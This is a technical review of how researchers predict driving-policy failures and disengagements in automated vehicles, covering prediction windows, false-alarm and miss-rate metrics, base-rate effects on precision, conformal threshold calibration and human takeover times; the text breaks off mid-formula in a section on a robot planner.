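# Predicting driving-policy failures and disengagements in automated vehicles

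## What counts as a driving failure, and what is a failure predictor asked to do?

A driving policy is the software that turns an automated vehicle's sensor input into steering, braking and acceleration, or into a planned path. A failure predictor is a model that monitors the policy while the vehicle drives and estimates the chance that the policy will fail within a stated time, usually a few seconds. If the predictor gives a warning, the vehicle can slow down, or pass control to a person or a simpler controller, before the failure happens.

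Failure prediction is older than today's self-driving cars. Engineers of large computer systems wanted to know that a server was about to fail while there was still time to act. *Proactive Fault Management* (Salfner, 2010) defined the task as using data gathered while the system runs to identify situations that will probably develop into a failure. The output can be a yes or no, or a score for how failure-prone the situation is. With a score, the engineer also has to choose a threshold above which the predictor raises an alarm.

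A driving failure is harder to define than a server outage. What researchers count as a failure depends on how the driving policy works, who is supposed to be watching the road, and what the test vehicles happened to record.

### The software and the person at the wheel

In a modular stack, separate programs run in sequence, and each passes its results to the next. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) gives the usual order. Perception finds and classifies objects in the sensor data, marks the drivable area, and estimates other road users' positions and speeds. Prediction forecasts their paths over the next several seconds. Planning computes the vehicle's own path, and control converts that path into steering, throttle and brake commands. Engineers can debug, improve or replace each module separately, but weaknesses arise where the modules connect. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous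 Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) notes that engineers may tune perception to score well on object detection in ways that barely help the planner, and that the planner works from a simplified picture that omits some of the sensor data.

An end-to-end planner is one trained network, or a chain of networks trained together, that maps sensor input to a planned path. Early systems mapped camera images directly to steering angles. One of them, PilotNet (2016), learned from human demonstrations and drove on real roads. Newer systems mostly output a path, and many keep readable internal structure, such as a bird's-eye map of the scene. They are still end-to-end under Guan and colleagues' definition, because training shapes the whole chain towards the final driving behaviour. This reduces problems at the interfaces between components but makes faults harder to trace. Joint training can also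 produce shortcuts, such as relying on the car's current motion and underusing the camera.

Who has to act on a warning depends on the level of automation. SAE International's *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines six levels, from 0 to 5. The level depends on which feature is engaged, so one car can operate at different levels on the same trip. At level 2, the feature steers and controls the speed, but the human is still driving and, according to PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), must supervise constantly. At level 3, the system does all the driving, but the human must be available to take over on request. At level 4, the system is fully responsible within a limited service area and needs no human driver, according to *Levels of Automation*, a summary by the US road-safety regulator NHTSA. These roles are defined by what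 the design expects of people, so someone who ignores the road while using adaptive cruise control still counts as the driver.

A level 2 warning goes to someone who should already be watching the road, while the person receiving a level 3 warning may be reading. *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Systems* (Kuhn, 2022), a doctoral thesis written in cooperation with BMW, cites a driving-simulator experiment in which inattentive people needed up to 40 seconds to regain full control. At level 4 there may be nobody to warn, so the vehicle needs its own response, such as a minimal-risk manoeuvre (an automated stop or pull-over).

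### Five events that researchers count as failure

Collisions and road departures are the plainest driving failures. *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco and Calzana, 2019) predicts only these two, which it calls misbehaviours, and uses a set of 765 built in a driving simulator. It chooses them because a single steering output is hard to mark as wrong. Nobody knows the ideal angle for a new scene, and no obvious threshold separates a deviation from an error. It is clear, however, whether a series of slightly poor angles has put the car off the road, and that is the harm people care about. But this definition leaves out near misses, running a red light when nobody is crossing, and stopping dead in the middle of a junction. Crashes on public roads are also too rare to supply much training data, since a safety driver usually steps in first.

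A failure can be defined as a large deviation from human driving, which requires no crash. Hecker, Dai and Van Gool (2018), in *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, ran a camera-based driving network on recorded trips and marked a failure wherever its steering angle or speed differed from the human driver's by at least a set threshold. This method labels every recorded kilometre without needing a safety driver or causing damage, but it makes one person's choice the standard. As Guan and colleagues observe, a recorded path is what one driver did under one history of interactions. If waiting and going are both reasonable and the human went, a policy that waits is marked as failing. The thresholds also ignore context, even though a difference of a few degrees in steering matters far more beside a cyclist than on an empty road.

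The remaining two events are disengagements, which end automated driving. Kuhn separates them by who starts them. An automatic disengagement happens when the vehicle violates one of its built-in safety requirements, for example because it is too close to another car, its object detections are too uncertain, or its sensor data are too poor. Automatic disengagements cover only problems that engineers foresaw and wrote a check for, so they miss errors that pass the checks, such as when the perception software confidently labels a pedestrian as a signpost. A predictor trained only on automatic disengagements would partly be learning when a known rule will be triggered.

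A manual disengagement happens when the safety driver takes control because the situation looks unsafe. The automation would otherwise have carried on, so these disengagements include errors that the vehicle's own checks miss. Labeling them takes little extra effort because test drives need a safety driver anyway. However, once the driver has intervened, nobody can observe whether the vehicle would have coped, and Kuhn acknowledges that not every disengagement would have ended in a crash. Some disengagements are not caused by a faulty policy, which is why *DRARL* (2025) sorts them by cause before learning from them. California DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* supports replacing the state's disengagement reports, citing overreporting of routine deactivations.

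All five are failures of the whole system. When a perception network mislabels a patch of road, Kuhn calls it a component-level failure. System-level failures typically result from one or more of these, but many component-level failures do no harm, so a predictor of driving failures has to identify the ones that will lead to a system-level failure.

### The prediction task

Whichever event a researcher picks, the task has the same form. At time t, the predictor receives the observations of the last k seconds and estimates

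p(t) = P( failure between t + d and t + d + h | observations from t − k to t )

Here d is the minimum useful warning time, because a failure that arrives sooner than d leaves no time to respond. The horizon h is the length of the interval that the prediction covers. The same quantities appear in failure prediction for computer networks. *Optimizing Failure Prediction Time Windows Through Genetic Algorithms and Random Forests* (Navarro González, Andión Jiménez and Dueñas López, 2018) lists an observation window, a lead time that must exceed a minimal warning time, and a validity period for the prediction.

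For example, a car travelling at 10 metres per second (36 km/h) in a country that drives on the right is approaching a left turn across the oncoming lane, with no signal to hold back oncoming traffic. The policy is going to turn into a gap that is too short. For simplicity, the failure here is the moment the car enters the oncoming lane. If the vehicle brakes by itself, with a delay of half a second and a deceleration of 4 metres per second squared, it travels 5 metres before the brakes act and another 12.5 metres before it stops. At its present speed it covers those 17.5 metres in 1.75 seconds, so d is about 2 seconds. For an alert driver who takes a second and a half to react, d is nearly 3 seconds. A driver who needs 40 seconds would have to get the alarm 400 metres before the turn. At that point the oncoming car is probably not yet in view, in which case even a well-designed predictor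 would have no evidence on which to base a warning.

If d is 2 seconds and h is 3, the correct answer is still "no" when the car is 70 metres from the oncoming lane, because the failure is 7 seconds away. The answer becomes "yes" at 50 metres and stays "yes" until 20 metres, after which an alarm comes too late to help. The horizon is therefore the period in which an alarm is both correct and useful. If h were a tenth of a second, a single poor reading could make the predictor miss the failure. If h were 10 seconds, the "yes" would begin at 120 metres. At a turn like this, as Guan and colleagues describe it, a vehicle may wait, creep or proceed depending on subtle cues, and most of those cues are missing at 120 metres. A predictor could learn at most that the policy fails more often on left turns than on straight roads, so it would raise alarms at many turns that the policy handles well.

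Published choices vary widely. Hecker and colleagues used about one second of video to predict whether any failure would occur between the present and 2 seconds ahead, which makes d zero. Kuhn tried inputs of 1 to 5 seconds and labelled all samples from the ten seconds before a disengagement as failures. He stopped at ten because a car at 50 km/h covers almost 140 metres in that time, and the cause of the failure may still be far away. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) varied the horizon in a monitor that rejects actions likely to make the vehicle's mission infeasible. With horizons of one and two steps, the monitor reacted too late. On fault-free runs, the rate of needless rejections rose from 1% at one step to 8% at four and 11% at six, then fell to 2% at eight, so a longer horizon does not always produce more false alarms. Four steps gave the best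 compromise in that benchmark.

Whether the left turn fails also depends on what the policy is about to do, which the formula doesn't show explicitly. The same scene is safe if the policy plans to wait. *LaND* (2020), a system for a mobile robot, uses a model that takes the current observation and a sequence of future actions as input, and outputs a probability of disengagement for each step.

### Two neighbouring tasks

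Detecting a failure already under way is a different and easier task than predicting one. In the example, a detector would fire when the car is already in the oncoming lane. The two tasks overlap when d is zero. The interval that Hecker and colleagues use includes the present instant, so their predictor's score counts recognising that the network is deviating from the human now as well as foreseeing that it will. The score is therefore weaker evidence of usable warning than it seems.

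Accident prediction usually concerns other people's driving. Its models are trained on dashcam and news footage of crashes to estimate which vehicles in view are about to collide. The methods overlap with those of failure prediction, and their success encouraged Kuhn, but the two fields predict different events. If an oncoming driver swerves across the line and hits an automated car that is waiting correctly, the accident isn't a failure of the car's policy. The policy can also fail without an accident, as when the car pulls into a gap that is too short and the oncoming driver brakes hard enough to avoid a collision.

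### How predictors differ

Some predictors learn from recorded failures. Kuhn trained classifiers on 2,549 disengagements from six months of BMW test drives and an equal number of uneventful sequences. Hecker and colleagues trained a driving network on one part of their data, trained a predictor on the network's errors in a second part, and tested both on a third. They kept the first two parts separate because a network makes unrealistically few errors on its own training data. Training on recorded failures lets a predictor learn what actually goes wrong with a particular policy, including the mistakes the policy makes with high confidence. However, this approach needs many failures, and the next one may not resemble them.

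Stocco and Calzana argue that unexpected conditions are by definition unknown at training time, since engineers would otherwise have used them to train a better policy. Their predictor learns only from normal driving and raises an alarm when the camera image is too unlike what it has learned. It therefore needs no examples of failure, but it measures only unfamiliarity, and a policy may drive well past an odd building yet misjudge a gap on an ordinary street. Normal runs can also be used to set the alarm threshold. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) calibrates its thresholds on successful runs, so that the chance of a false alarm in a new successful run of the same kind stays below a chosen bound.

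Predictors also differ in the data they use. A black-box predictor uses only the policy's inputs and outputs, such as camera images, the vehicle's speed and steering, and the planned path. It works with any policy, even after a redesign. A white-box predictor also uses the policy's internal values, which may show signs of trouble before the steering is affected, but it needs access to the network and has to change when the network does. Stocco and Calzana chose a black-box predictor partly because the simplest internal signals, such as the probabilities a network assigns to its own answers, are unreliable measures of confidence in complex networks.

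The last choice is whether to test in open or closed loop. An open-loop test runs the policy on recorded driving, where its choices change nothing. Such a test is easy to run and repeatable, and the images are real, but a mistake that would have caused a crash appears only as a deviation from the recorded driving. In a closed-loop test, the policy's choices determine what happens next, so small errors can build up until the car leaves the road, or the policy can recover from them. Only a closed-loop test can show whether acting on the alarm prevents the failure. Most closed-loop testing takes place in simulators, whose images and traffic differ from real ones.

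Four measures recur across designs. The miss rate is the share of failures that come without a timely alarm. The false-alarm rate is the share of failure-free windows that raise an alarm, though some researchers report it as false alarms per hour of driving. Precision is the share of alarms that precede a failure. All three depend on the alarm threshold, and lowering it catches more failures but raises more false alarms. The fourth measure, AUROC, is the area under the curve that plots failures caught against false alarms as the threshold varies, so it doesn't depend on any single threshold. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-failure, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

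## How are lead time, false alarms and misses measured?

A failure predictor produces a stream of scores, often ten or more a second. Miss rate, false-alarm rate, precision and lead time are all calculated from alarms, so researchers first have to turn the scores into alarms and then decide which alarm belongs to which failure. Two teams that do this differently could publish quite different figures from the same scores and crashes.

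### From scores to alarms

In Stocco and Calzana's best predictors, a network compresses and reconstructs each camera image, and the reconstruction error is the score. One odd frame can raise the error without affecting the driving, so they average the last few scores. Averaging removes brief false alarms but also delays correct alarms. For example, if the score jumps from 0 to 1 and stays there, a 20-frame average at ten frames a second takes one second to reach a threshold of 0.5, which shortens the lead time by one second.

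Stocco and Calzana fit a curve to the errors on images from normal driving and set the threshold where 5% of those errors should exceed it. In familiar conditions, one of their best predictors raised alarms in 4.6% of windows, close to the intended 5%. In simulated rain, fog, snow and changing light, it caught 77% of the misbehaviours, with a false-alarm rate of 11.9%. With the threshold set for 1%, it caught 56%, with a false-alarm rate of 5.2%. *DeepGuard* (2021), which uses the same kind of predictor, reports that a threshold set for 1% left almost no detections.

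To match alarms to crashes, Stocco and Calzana cut each drive into windows of 30 frames, about 3 seconds. An alarm counts as a hit if it falls in the window that ends 50 frames before the crash, because the car needs those last 4 seconds or more to react. If the first alarm comes later, the crash is a miss. They skip the 60 frames after a crash, while the car gets back on the road, and treat the remaining windows as normal.

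Under this rule, an alarm ten seconds before a crash is a false alarm, because the window for a hit starts only 7 or 8 seconds before the crash. It would also be a false alarm under Hecker and colleagues' 2-second horizon, but a hit under Kuhn's ten-second labelling. *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control* (Farid, Snyder and colleagues, 2022) counts any alarm between the start of a run and the failure as a hit, even one frame before the crash, although the paper's drone needs half a second to stop.

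It's hard to say which rule is right because that depends on why the alarm came on. A ten-second warning is useful if the policy has already misread the roadworks ahead, but if the alarm came on because it was raining, the crash may have followed by coincidence. Stocco and Calzana found that their predictors did almost as well 6 seconds before a crash as closer to it, and suspect that the steadily worsening weather in their simulator is partly responsible.

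Studies also need a rule for counting repeated alarms. Stocco and Calzana assume that the first false alarm starts a safety response, so they drop the false alarms that directly follow it. They report 16,242 normal windows for a predictor that never raised an alarm, but only 8,649 for the predictor with the 11.9% false-alarm rate. If the missing windows are all repeated false alarms, as the rule implies, that predictor was raising an alarm during 53% of normal driving. The 11.9% figure is closer to the number of separate interruptions, while the 53% figure shows how much of the drive the vehicle would spend responding to them.

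Another shortcut, point adjustment, counts every frame of a failure interval as detected if the detector flags any one of them. *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (2026) cites two studies showing that this inflates the scores of near-random detectors. For example, a detector that flags 3% of frames at random has a 95% chance of flagging at least one frame in a 100-frame failure interval, and point adjustment then counts all 100 as detected.

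The moment of failure can be uncertain. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, reviewed 6,206 takeovers from driver-assistance systems on real roads. In 65.6% of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, drivers had begun to act before the logged disengagement. If a researcher measures lead time up to the log entry, an alarm can count as a prediction even if it comes after the driver has started braking. A predictor that reads the pedal signal could therefore score well by detecting takeovers that are already under way.

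Average lead times usually cover only the failures that the predictor caught, so a predictor that catches a few slow, obvious failures can appear to give more warning than one that also catches sudden ones. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), on networks that turn images and instructions into robot movements, also covers only detected failures and reports detection time as a fraction of the run. That fraction is of little use for driving, because the time a car needs to brake doesn't grow with the length of the trip. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) is more helpful because it plots accuracy against detection time across a range of thresholds. Lead time needs to be reported with accuracy because a predictor whose alarm is always on has the longest lead time.

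### What rare failures do to precision

Suppose a predictor catches 86% of failures at a 15% false-alarm rate, roughly what Kuhn reached with BMW's test fleet. An hour of driving contains 360 ten-second windows. If one of them precedes a failure, the predictor will raise an average of 0.86 correct alarms and about 54 false ones (359 × 0.15). Its precision, the share of alarms that are correct, is therefore 0.86 / (0.86 + 53.85), or about 1.6%.

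One failure an hour is a high but plausible rate. *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2019) notes that Comma AI, which makes the driver-assistance software openpilot, claimed one disengagement an hour in 2018. The same paper tested openpilot in simulation and counted a failure when the car came within 0.1 seconds of a collision. About one ten-second run in 10,000 failed, or about one failure in 28 hours. A mature system might fail once in 1,000 hours. The table applies the same predictor to each case.

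| How often the policy fails | False alarms for each failure caught | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Half of all windows (a balanced test set) | 0.17 | 85% |
| Once an hour | 63 | 1.6% |
| Once in 28 hours | 1,700 | 0.06% |
| Once in 1,000 hours | 63,000 | 0.0016% |

The predictor performs equally well in every row. At one failure in 1,000 hours, it still raises 54 false alarms an hour, which amounts to 54,000 for each failure. To make half of its alarms correct while still catching 86% of failures, engineers would have to cut false alarms to about one every 1,160 hours, or 2.4 per million windows.

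A balanced test set hides all this because it contains as many failures as normal windows. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of normal windows that raise no alarm, also hides it, because it would be 85.5% in every row of the table. So does AUROC, because adding another thousand hours of uneventful driving changes neither the share of failures caught nor the share of normal windows that raise an alarm.

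A precision-recall curve changes with how common failures are in the test data. It plots precision against the share of failures caught as the threshold moves, so each extra false alarm lowers it. In Stocco and Calzana's results, the predictor that caught 77% of misbehaviours has an AUROC of 0.92, but the area under its precision-recall curve is only 0.32. At the 5% setting, its precision was 28% in a deliberately difficult simulation. With the same hit and false-alarm rates, its precision would have been 87% on a test set split evenly between failures and normal driving.

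The area under a precision-recall curve also depends on how common failures were in the test. A predictor that guesses at random scores roughly the share of windows that end in failure, so areas from different test sets aren't comparable. False alarms per hour are easier to compare across test sets. Stocco and Calzana's 16,242 normal windows amount to about 13.5 hours of driving, and the predictor raised 1,027 separate false alarms in them, or 76 an hour. With one failure an hour, its precision would be about 1%. The hourly figure also accounts for window length, since a 15% false-alarm rate means 54 false alarms an hour with ten-second windows but 108 with five-second windows.

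### Choosing a threshold by cost

Whether 54 false alarms an hour are too many depends on what each one costs. Let p be the chance that a failure is coming. C_false is the cost of an alarm when nothing was going to happen, for instance needless braking, and C_miss is the loss from a failure without an alarm. If the predictor raises an alarm, the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_false. If it stays silent, the expected cost is p × C_miss. The alarm is the cheaper choice when

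p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, alarms are justified on average when their precision is above 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. A precision of 1.6% is therefore acceptable, even if the alarms are annoying, but 0.0016% is too low.

The rule assumes that an alarm averts the whole loss, but often it won't. If an alarm prevents the loss only a fraction *a* of the time, C_miss in the denominator becomes *a* × C_miss. If *a* is 0.1, the threshold in the example rises from 0.1% to about 1%. The rule also assumes that each false alarm does the same harm, although after 50 of them a driver may ignore the next alarm.

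If misses and false alarms count equally, a predictor should raise an alarm only when the chance of failure is above one half. Farid and colleagues give a toy example in which such a predictor misses every failure. An observation and a hidden disturbance each take a random value between −1 and 1, and the robot fails if their sum is at least 1, which happens 12.5% of the time. Even when the observation has its highest possible value, the chance of failure is only 50%, so a predictor that minimises its total errors never raises an alarm. It is right 87.5% of the time, and more data wouldn't help it catch failures. Farid and colleagues instead weight the miss rate and the false-alarm rate separately during training, so that the rarity of failures doesn't stop the predictor from raising alarms.

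The value of p also depends on the share of failures in the training data. A predictor trained on equal numbers of failures and normal windows learns probabilities that hold only if half of all windows end in failure. In that case, an output of 0.9 means the odds of failure are 9 to 1. If only one window in 360 ends in failure, the same output means odds of 9 to 359, or about a 2.4% chance of failure. Putting the raw 0.9 into the cost rule will therefore raise far too many alarms.

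### Guaranteeing a miss rate

It is hard to agree on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm, so some researchers set a tolerable miss rate and look for the threshold that achieves it. Conformal calibration finds this threshold using a small number of recorded failures.

Suppose engineers have n recorded failures that the predictor didn't see in training. For each one, they note the highest score it reached while there was still time to act. They sort these n scores and set the alarm threshold at the k-th lowest. Now a new failure occurs. If it is the same sort of event as the recorded ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the combined ranking. The predictor misses it only if the score falls below the threshold, which means that it must take one of the k lowest places. So

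P( miss ) ≤ k / (n + 1)

With 19 failures and the threshold at their lowest score, the bound on the miss rate is 1/20, or 5%. With 99 failures, setting the threshold at the fifth-lowest score gives the same bound and depends less on a single unusual failure. The bound holds even if the predictor is poor, and whatever distribution its scores follow.

*Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) applied a slightly looser version of this bound to a driver-warning system. Software forecast where other road users would go and scored each situation by the predicted distance to them, counting those in the car's direction of travel as closer. A situation was unsafe if another road user actually came too close, so the test concerns dangerous encounters rather than driving-policy errors. On recorded drives from Boston and Singapore, with 50 to 70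 unsafe examples for calibration, the miss rate stayed within the bound and the false-alarm rate was well below 1%.

A guaranteed miss rate is of little use without the false-alarm rate. In Luo and colleagues' test on a robot that picks up objects, a miss rate of 5% came with a false-alarm rate of 11%. When they replaced the robot's score with random numbers, the miss rate still met the bound, but 90% to 95% of safe attempts raised an alarm.

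The method needs at least 99 failures to bound the miss rate at 1%. Luo and colleagues prove that, for warning systems that use only the ranking of scores, the false-alarm rate is at least 1 − (n + 1) × ε, where n is the number of failures and ε is the maximum allowed miss rate. With 19 failures and a maximum miss rate of 1%, at least 80% of safe situations would trigger an alarm.

The 5% is also an average over all the sets of 19 failures that engineers might have collected, and they have only one set. The threshold's true miss rate exceeds 5% if none of the 19 came from the lowest-scoring 5% of failures, which has a 38% chance (0.95 to the power of 19). *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) describes an alternative, the Neyman-Pearson umbrella algorithm, which also picks a threshold from ranked scores but keeps the error below the chosen level with high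 probability. By the same calculation, 95% confidence in a miss rate below 5% requires 59 failures. The extra failures seem worth collecting for a vehicle fleet, which will run with one threshold for a long time.

Farid and colleagues also want a guarantee for the predictor that engineers actually have. They use PAC-Bayes theory, which bounds the error in new environments:

true error ≤ training error + √( (KL + ln(2√N / δ)) / 2N )

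N is the number of training environments, and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. The bound covers a distribution over predictors, and KL measures how far training on those environments moved that distribution from its starting point. If δ is 1%, the added term is at least 2.2 percentage points with 10,000 environments and at least 19 with 100, so the method suits simulators better than crash records.

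The drone's failure predictor was trained on 20,000 simulated environments, half of which were used for the bound. In the easier of two obstacle courses, the bound on the overall error rate was 12.8%, and the predictor was wrong in 10.1% of simulated runs and on one of 15 real flights. In the harder course, the bound was 15.4%, and the predictor was wrong on two of 15 real flights. It missed no crash in either course. But the drone's policy failed in 25% of simulated runs on one course and 51% on the other, so the base-rate problem hardly arose. In one of three tests with a robot arm lifting mugs, the error rate in real trials was slightly above the bound, at four in 30 (13.3%) against 13.0%.

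Later work has brought these guarantees closer to what a vehicle needs. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) counts a run as a miss if no alert comes at least 0.25 seconds before failure, so its bound on the miss rate accounts for lead time. After calibration on 50 unsafe runs, the measured miss rate stayed below the bound. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) extends the guarantee from single moments to whole runs and multiplies the miss-rate bound by the policy's failure rate. If a policy becomes unsafe in 20% of runs and the warning system misses at most 5% of those, at most 1% of all runs become unsafe without warning.

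All the conformal guarantees assume exchangeability, meaning that the recorded failures and the new one were equally likely to occur in any order. This is a weaker assumption than independence. Because the calibration uses only failures, the bound still holds if failures become rarer, as long as they remain the same sort of failure, but precision falls.

The assumption fails on new roads. If all 19 recorded failures happened on motorways, the calculation doesn't cover a junction in an old town, where failures may resemble ordinary driving and get lower scores from the predictor. A software update can also break the assumption, because the new policy fails in different places. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) adds a term to the miss bound for the total variation distance between the calibration and deployment distributions, which is the largest difference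 between the probabilities they assign to the same event. This term accounts for the change in conditions, but it is hard to use because nobody knows the distance for a road before driving there.

Many evaluations avoid the problem by shuffling their data. Luo and colleagues took one trajectory from each scene and mixed the scenes at random, and *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (2026) drew its calibration and test scenes at random from the same part of a Waymo dataset. Such tests confirm the mathematics but can't show how a method would perform in another city. An average miss rate can also hide a high miss rate in some conditions. If five-sixths of failures happen in dry weather with a 2% miss rate and the rest happen in rain with a 20% miss rate, the overall rate is 5%. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) found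 only one earlier conformal method aimed at adverse driving conditions, and that method's results combine all the conditions.

Calibrating a monitor only on successful runs bounds the false alarms per run but not the miss rate. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) calibrates a robot monitor this way and warns that changing conditions, worn hardware and drifting sensors weaken the false-alarm guarantee in real use.

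### How much warning a person needs

If the warning goes to a person, the minimum useful lead time depends on how fast people take over. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) collected 520 average takeover times from 129 studies, nearly all in simulators. Takeover time was measured from the takeover request, or from the critical event, to the driver's first intervention. The mean of these averages was 2.72 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.45 and a range of 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Drivers took 2.25 seconds on average in urgent situations and 3.95 seconds in the least urgent, and holding a phone or another device added about 1.3 seconds.

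Individual takeover times vary more than these averages do. In Eriksson and Stanton's *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), 26 people read a newspaper or monitored the system until the car prompted them to take over. With no emergency, they took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, according to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017). *Analysing the effect of gender on the human–machine interaction*, a study of level 3 automation, reports a mean of 3.98 seconds, a standard deviation of 1.85 seconds and a slowest response of 16.3 seconds. If those times follow a log-normal curve, the skewed shape that Zhang and colleagues found for the averages, a warning 4 seconds ahead comes too late for about 40% of drivers, and one driver in 20 needs more than 7.5 seconds.

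The danger continues after the driver first touches the brake or wheel. *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk* divides the takeover into two parts. Drivers took an average of 3.1 seconds to react and press a button, then another 3.9 seconds to regain control. The longest time to regain control was 21.2 seconds. On real roads, Wang and Zhou found that when drivers braked, the time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the automation had disengaged.

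Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and found recommended warning times of 5 to 15 seconds. They propose predicting each driver's takeover time and adding a buffer, which averaged 6 seconds in the experiments they compared. Drivers may mistake a very early takeover request for a false alarm and ignore it. They also calculated an average takeover time of only 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers. Those were probably test drivers watching the road, so their times are a poor guide to how quickly a passenger who is reading could take over.

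Some production-style warnings give much less lead time than any of these figures. In tests of two real cars, *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* found that the takeover request came about half a second before the car left its lane. A scoring rule that accepts any alarm before the failure would count those requests as hits.

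## Can a test fleet's past disengagements teach a model to foresee the next one?

A test fleet's log holds the camera images, speed, steering and planned path from the seconds before each disengagement, whether the safety driver took over or the car gave up control. A network trained on enough of these recordings could learn the signs that precede disengagements for that particular policy and recognise them the next time. The network can foresee failures if the recordings share signs of the policy going wrong, but if they mostly share a type of location, such as busy junctions, it may only have learned to recognise junctions.

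### Departures from human driving

Hecker and colleagues looked for departures from human driving in about 150,000 short sequences from a car that people drove around Switzerland. Their driving network received four camera frames, a quarter of a second apart, along with recent speeds and steering angles. It output the current steering-wheel angle and speed, which differed from the human driver's by an average of 3.66 degrees and 0.15 metres per second.

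The failure predictor is a second network with the same inputs and nearly the same design, but its last layers classify each sequence as "safe" or "hazardous". A sequence is hazardous if the deviation in the driving network's steering angle or speed exceeds its threshold within the next 2 seconds. Hecker and colleagues trained one predictor for each of three pairs of thresholds, from strict (5 degrees or 2 km/h) to lax (10 degrees or 5 km/h).

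To test the predictors, they imagined a person and the network sharing the driving. The person drives the scenes that the predictor ranks as most hazardous, and the network drives the rest. In the comparison case, the person drives just as much but takes over at regular intervals. The paper reports a "safety gain" over these regular handovers. The figures make sense only if the gain compares the failures that remain under each scheme, so that a gain of 154% means regular handovers leave 2.54 times as many failures as handovers chosen by the predictor. The table shows the reported gains and, in brackets, the share of all failures avoided if this interpretation is right.

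| Share of driving done by the person | 5° or 2 km/h | 7° or 3 km/h | 10° or 5 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +7% (16%) | +23% (27%) | +53% (41%) |
| 25% | +19% (37%) | +65% (54%) | +154% (70%) |
| 40% | +35% (56%) | +116% (72%) | +350% (87%) |

With the lax thresholds, a person who drives a quarter of the time avoids about 70% of the failures, compared with 25% for regular handovers. The gain is much smaller with the strict thresholds. Hecker and colleagues suspect that small, random variations in human steering add noise to the labels. Strict thresholds also count more scenes as failures, and if more than a quarter of all scenes are hazardous, a person driving a quarter of the time can't avoid them all, even if the model ranks the scenes perfectly.

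Some of the gain comes from a weakness of this driving network. It isn't given a route, so at a junction it has no way to tell whether the person is about to turn. Hecker and colleagues found that it failed more often at junctions, partly for this reason. The predictor could therefore score well by recognising junctions, and it would lose that advantage with a policy that is given the route. The test also assumes that handovers take no time and carry no penalty, although the person might drive for only a few seconds at a time.

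### Disagreement with a second steering network

Fridman, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Arguing Machines*, used 6,500 real disengagements from 420 hours in which Tesla's first-generation Autopilot controlled the steering and speed of 16 cars. They couldn't see Autopilot's internal workings, so they trained their own network to steer as Autopilot usually does, using camera footage from periods when Autopilot was keeping its lane. When the network's steering differs enough from Autopilot's, the system alerts the driver to pay attention.

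The calculation limits both steering angles to 10 degrees either way, divides them by 10, and adds up the differences over one second of video, which is 30 frames. The best threshold was a total of 10, which a steady difference of about 3.3 degrees would reach. It gave a mean error rate of 9.6%, which Fridman and colleagues report as 90.4% accuracy in predicting whether a disengagement would happen in the next 5 seconds. The experiment measured accuracy on one-second windows sampled evenly from periods with and without a disengagement, although the paper's abstract describes the figure as the share of difficult disengagements predicted. If the error rate were the same on both kinds of window, only about one alarm window in five would be correct at the fleet's actual rate of about 15 disengagements an hour.

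The paper's definition of a disengagement period makes the task easier. The period runs from 5 seconds before the disengagement to 1 second after it, so up to a sixth of the predictions come after the event. By then the driver is steering, and a network trained to imitate Autopilot may well disagree with the driver. Drivers who turn the wheel before Autopilot switches off could have a similar but probably smaller effect. In the takeovers that Wang and Zhou studied, the driver typically first braked or steered only 0.08 seconds before the logged disengagement.

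Disagreement also can't reveal a mistake that both systems make. Fridman and colleagues tested the idea on image classification too, using two well-known networks with different designs. The networks disagreed on 58% of the images that the main one got wrong and gave the same wrong answer on the other 42%.

The approach did badly on another fleet. Kuhn trained the same kind of steering network on BMW's recordings, and it predicted steering about as accurately as the original. But its disagreement with the BMW policy predicted disengagements barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.578. Kuhn's explanation is that two models won't necessarily differ in ways that reveal failures. The driving was also different, since Kuhn's recordings include many city streets, where a policy can fail by braking too late or pulling into too short a gap. Comparing steering angles can miss both errors. Kuhn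 also tested predictions further ahead and left out the second after the disengagement.

### Driving by predicted disengagements

*LaND* uses predicted disengagements to choose where a robot goes. A small wheeled robot drove along pavements while a person followed with a remote control. The person disengaged it when it hit an obstacle, entered the street or a driveway, or was about to do either. Over 17.4 km and six hours, the person disengaged it 1,926 times, about once every 9 metres.

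A planner generates 8,192 possible sequences of steering commands and scores each one, using a network's predicted chance of disengagement at each step h:

cost = Σ P( disengaged at step h ) + α × Σ ( command at step h − goal heading )²

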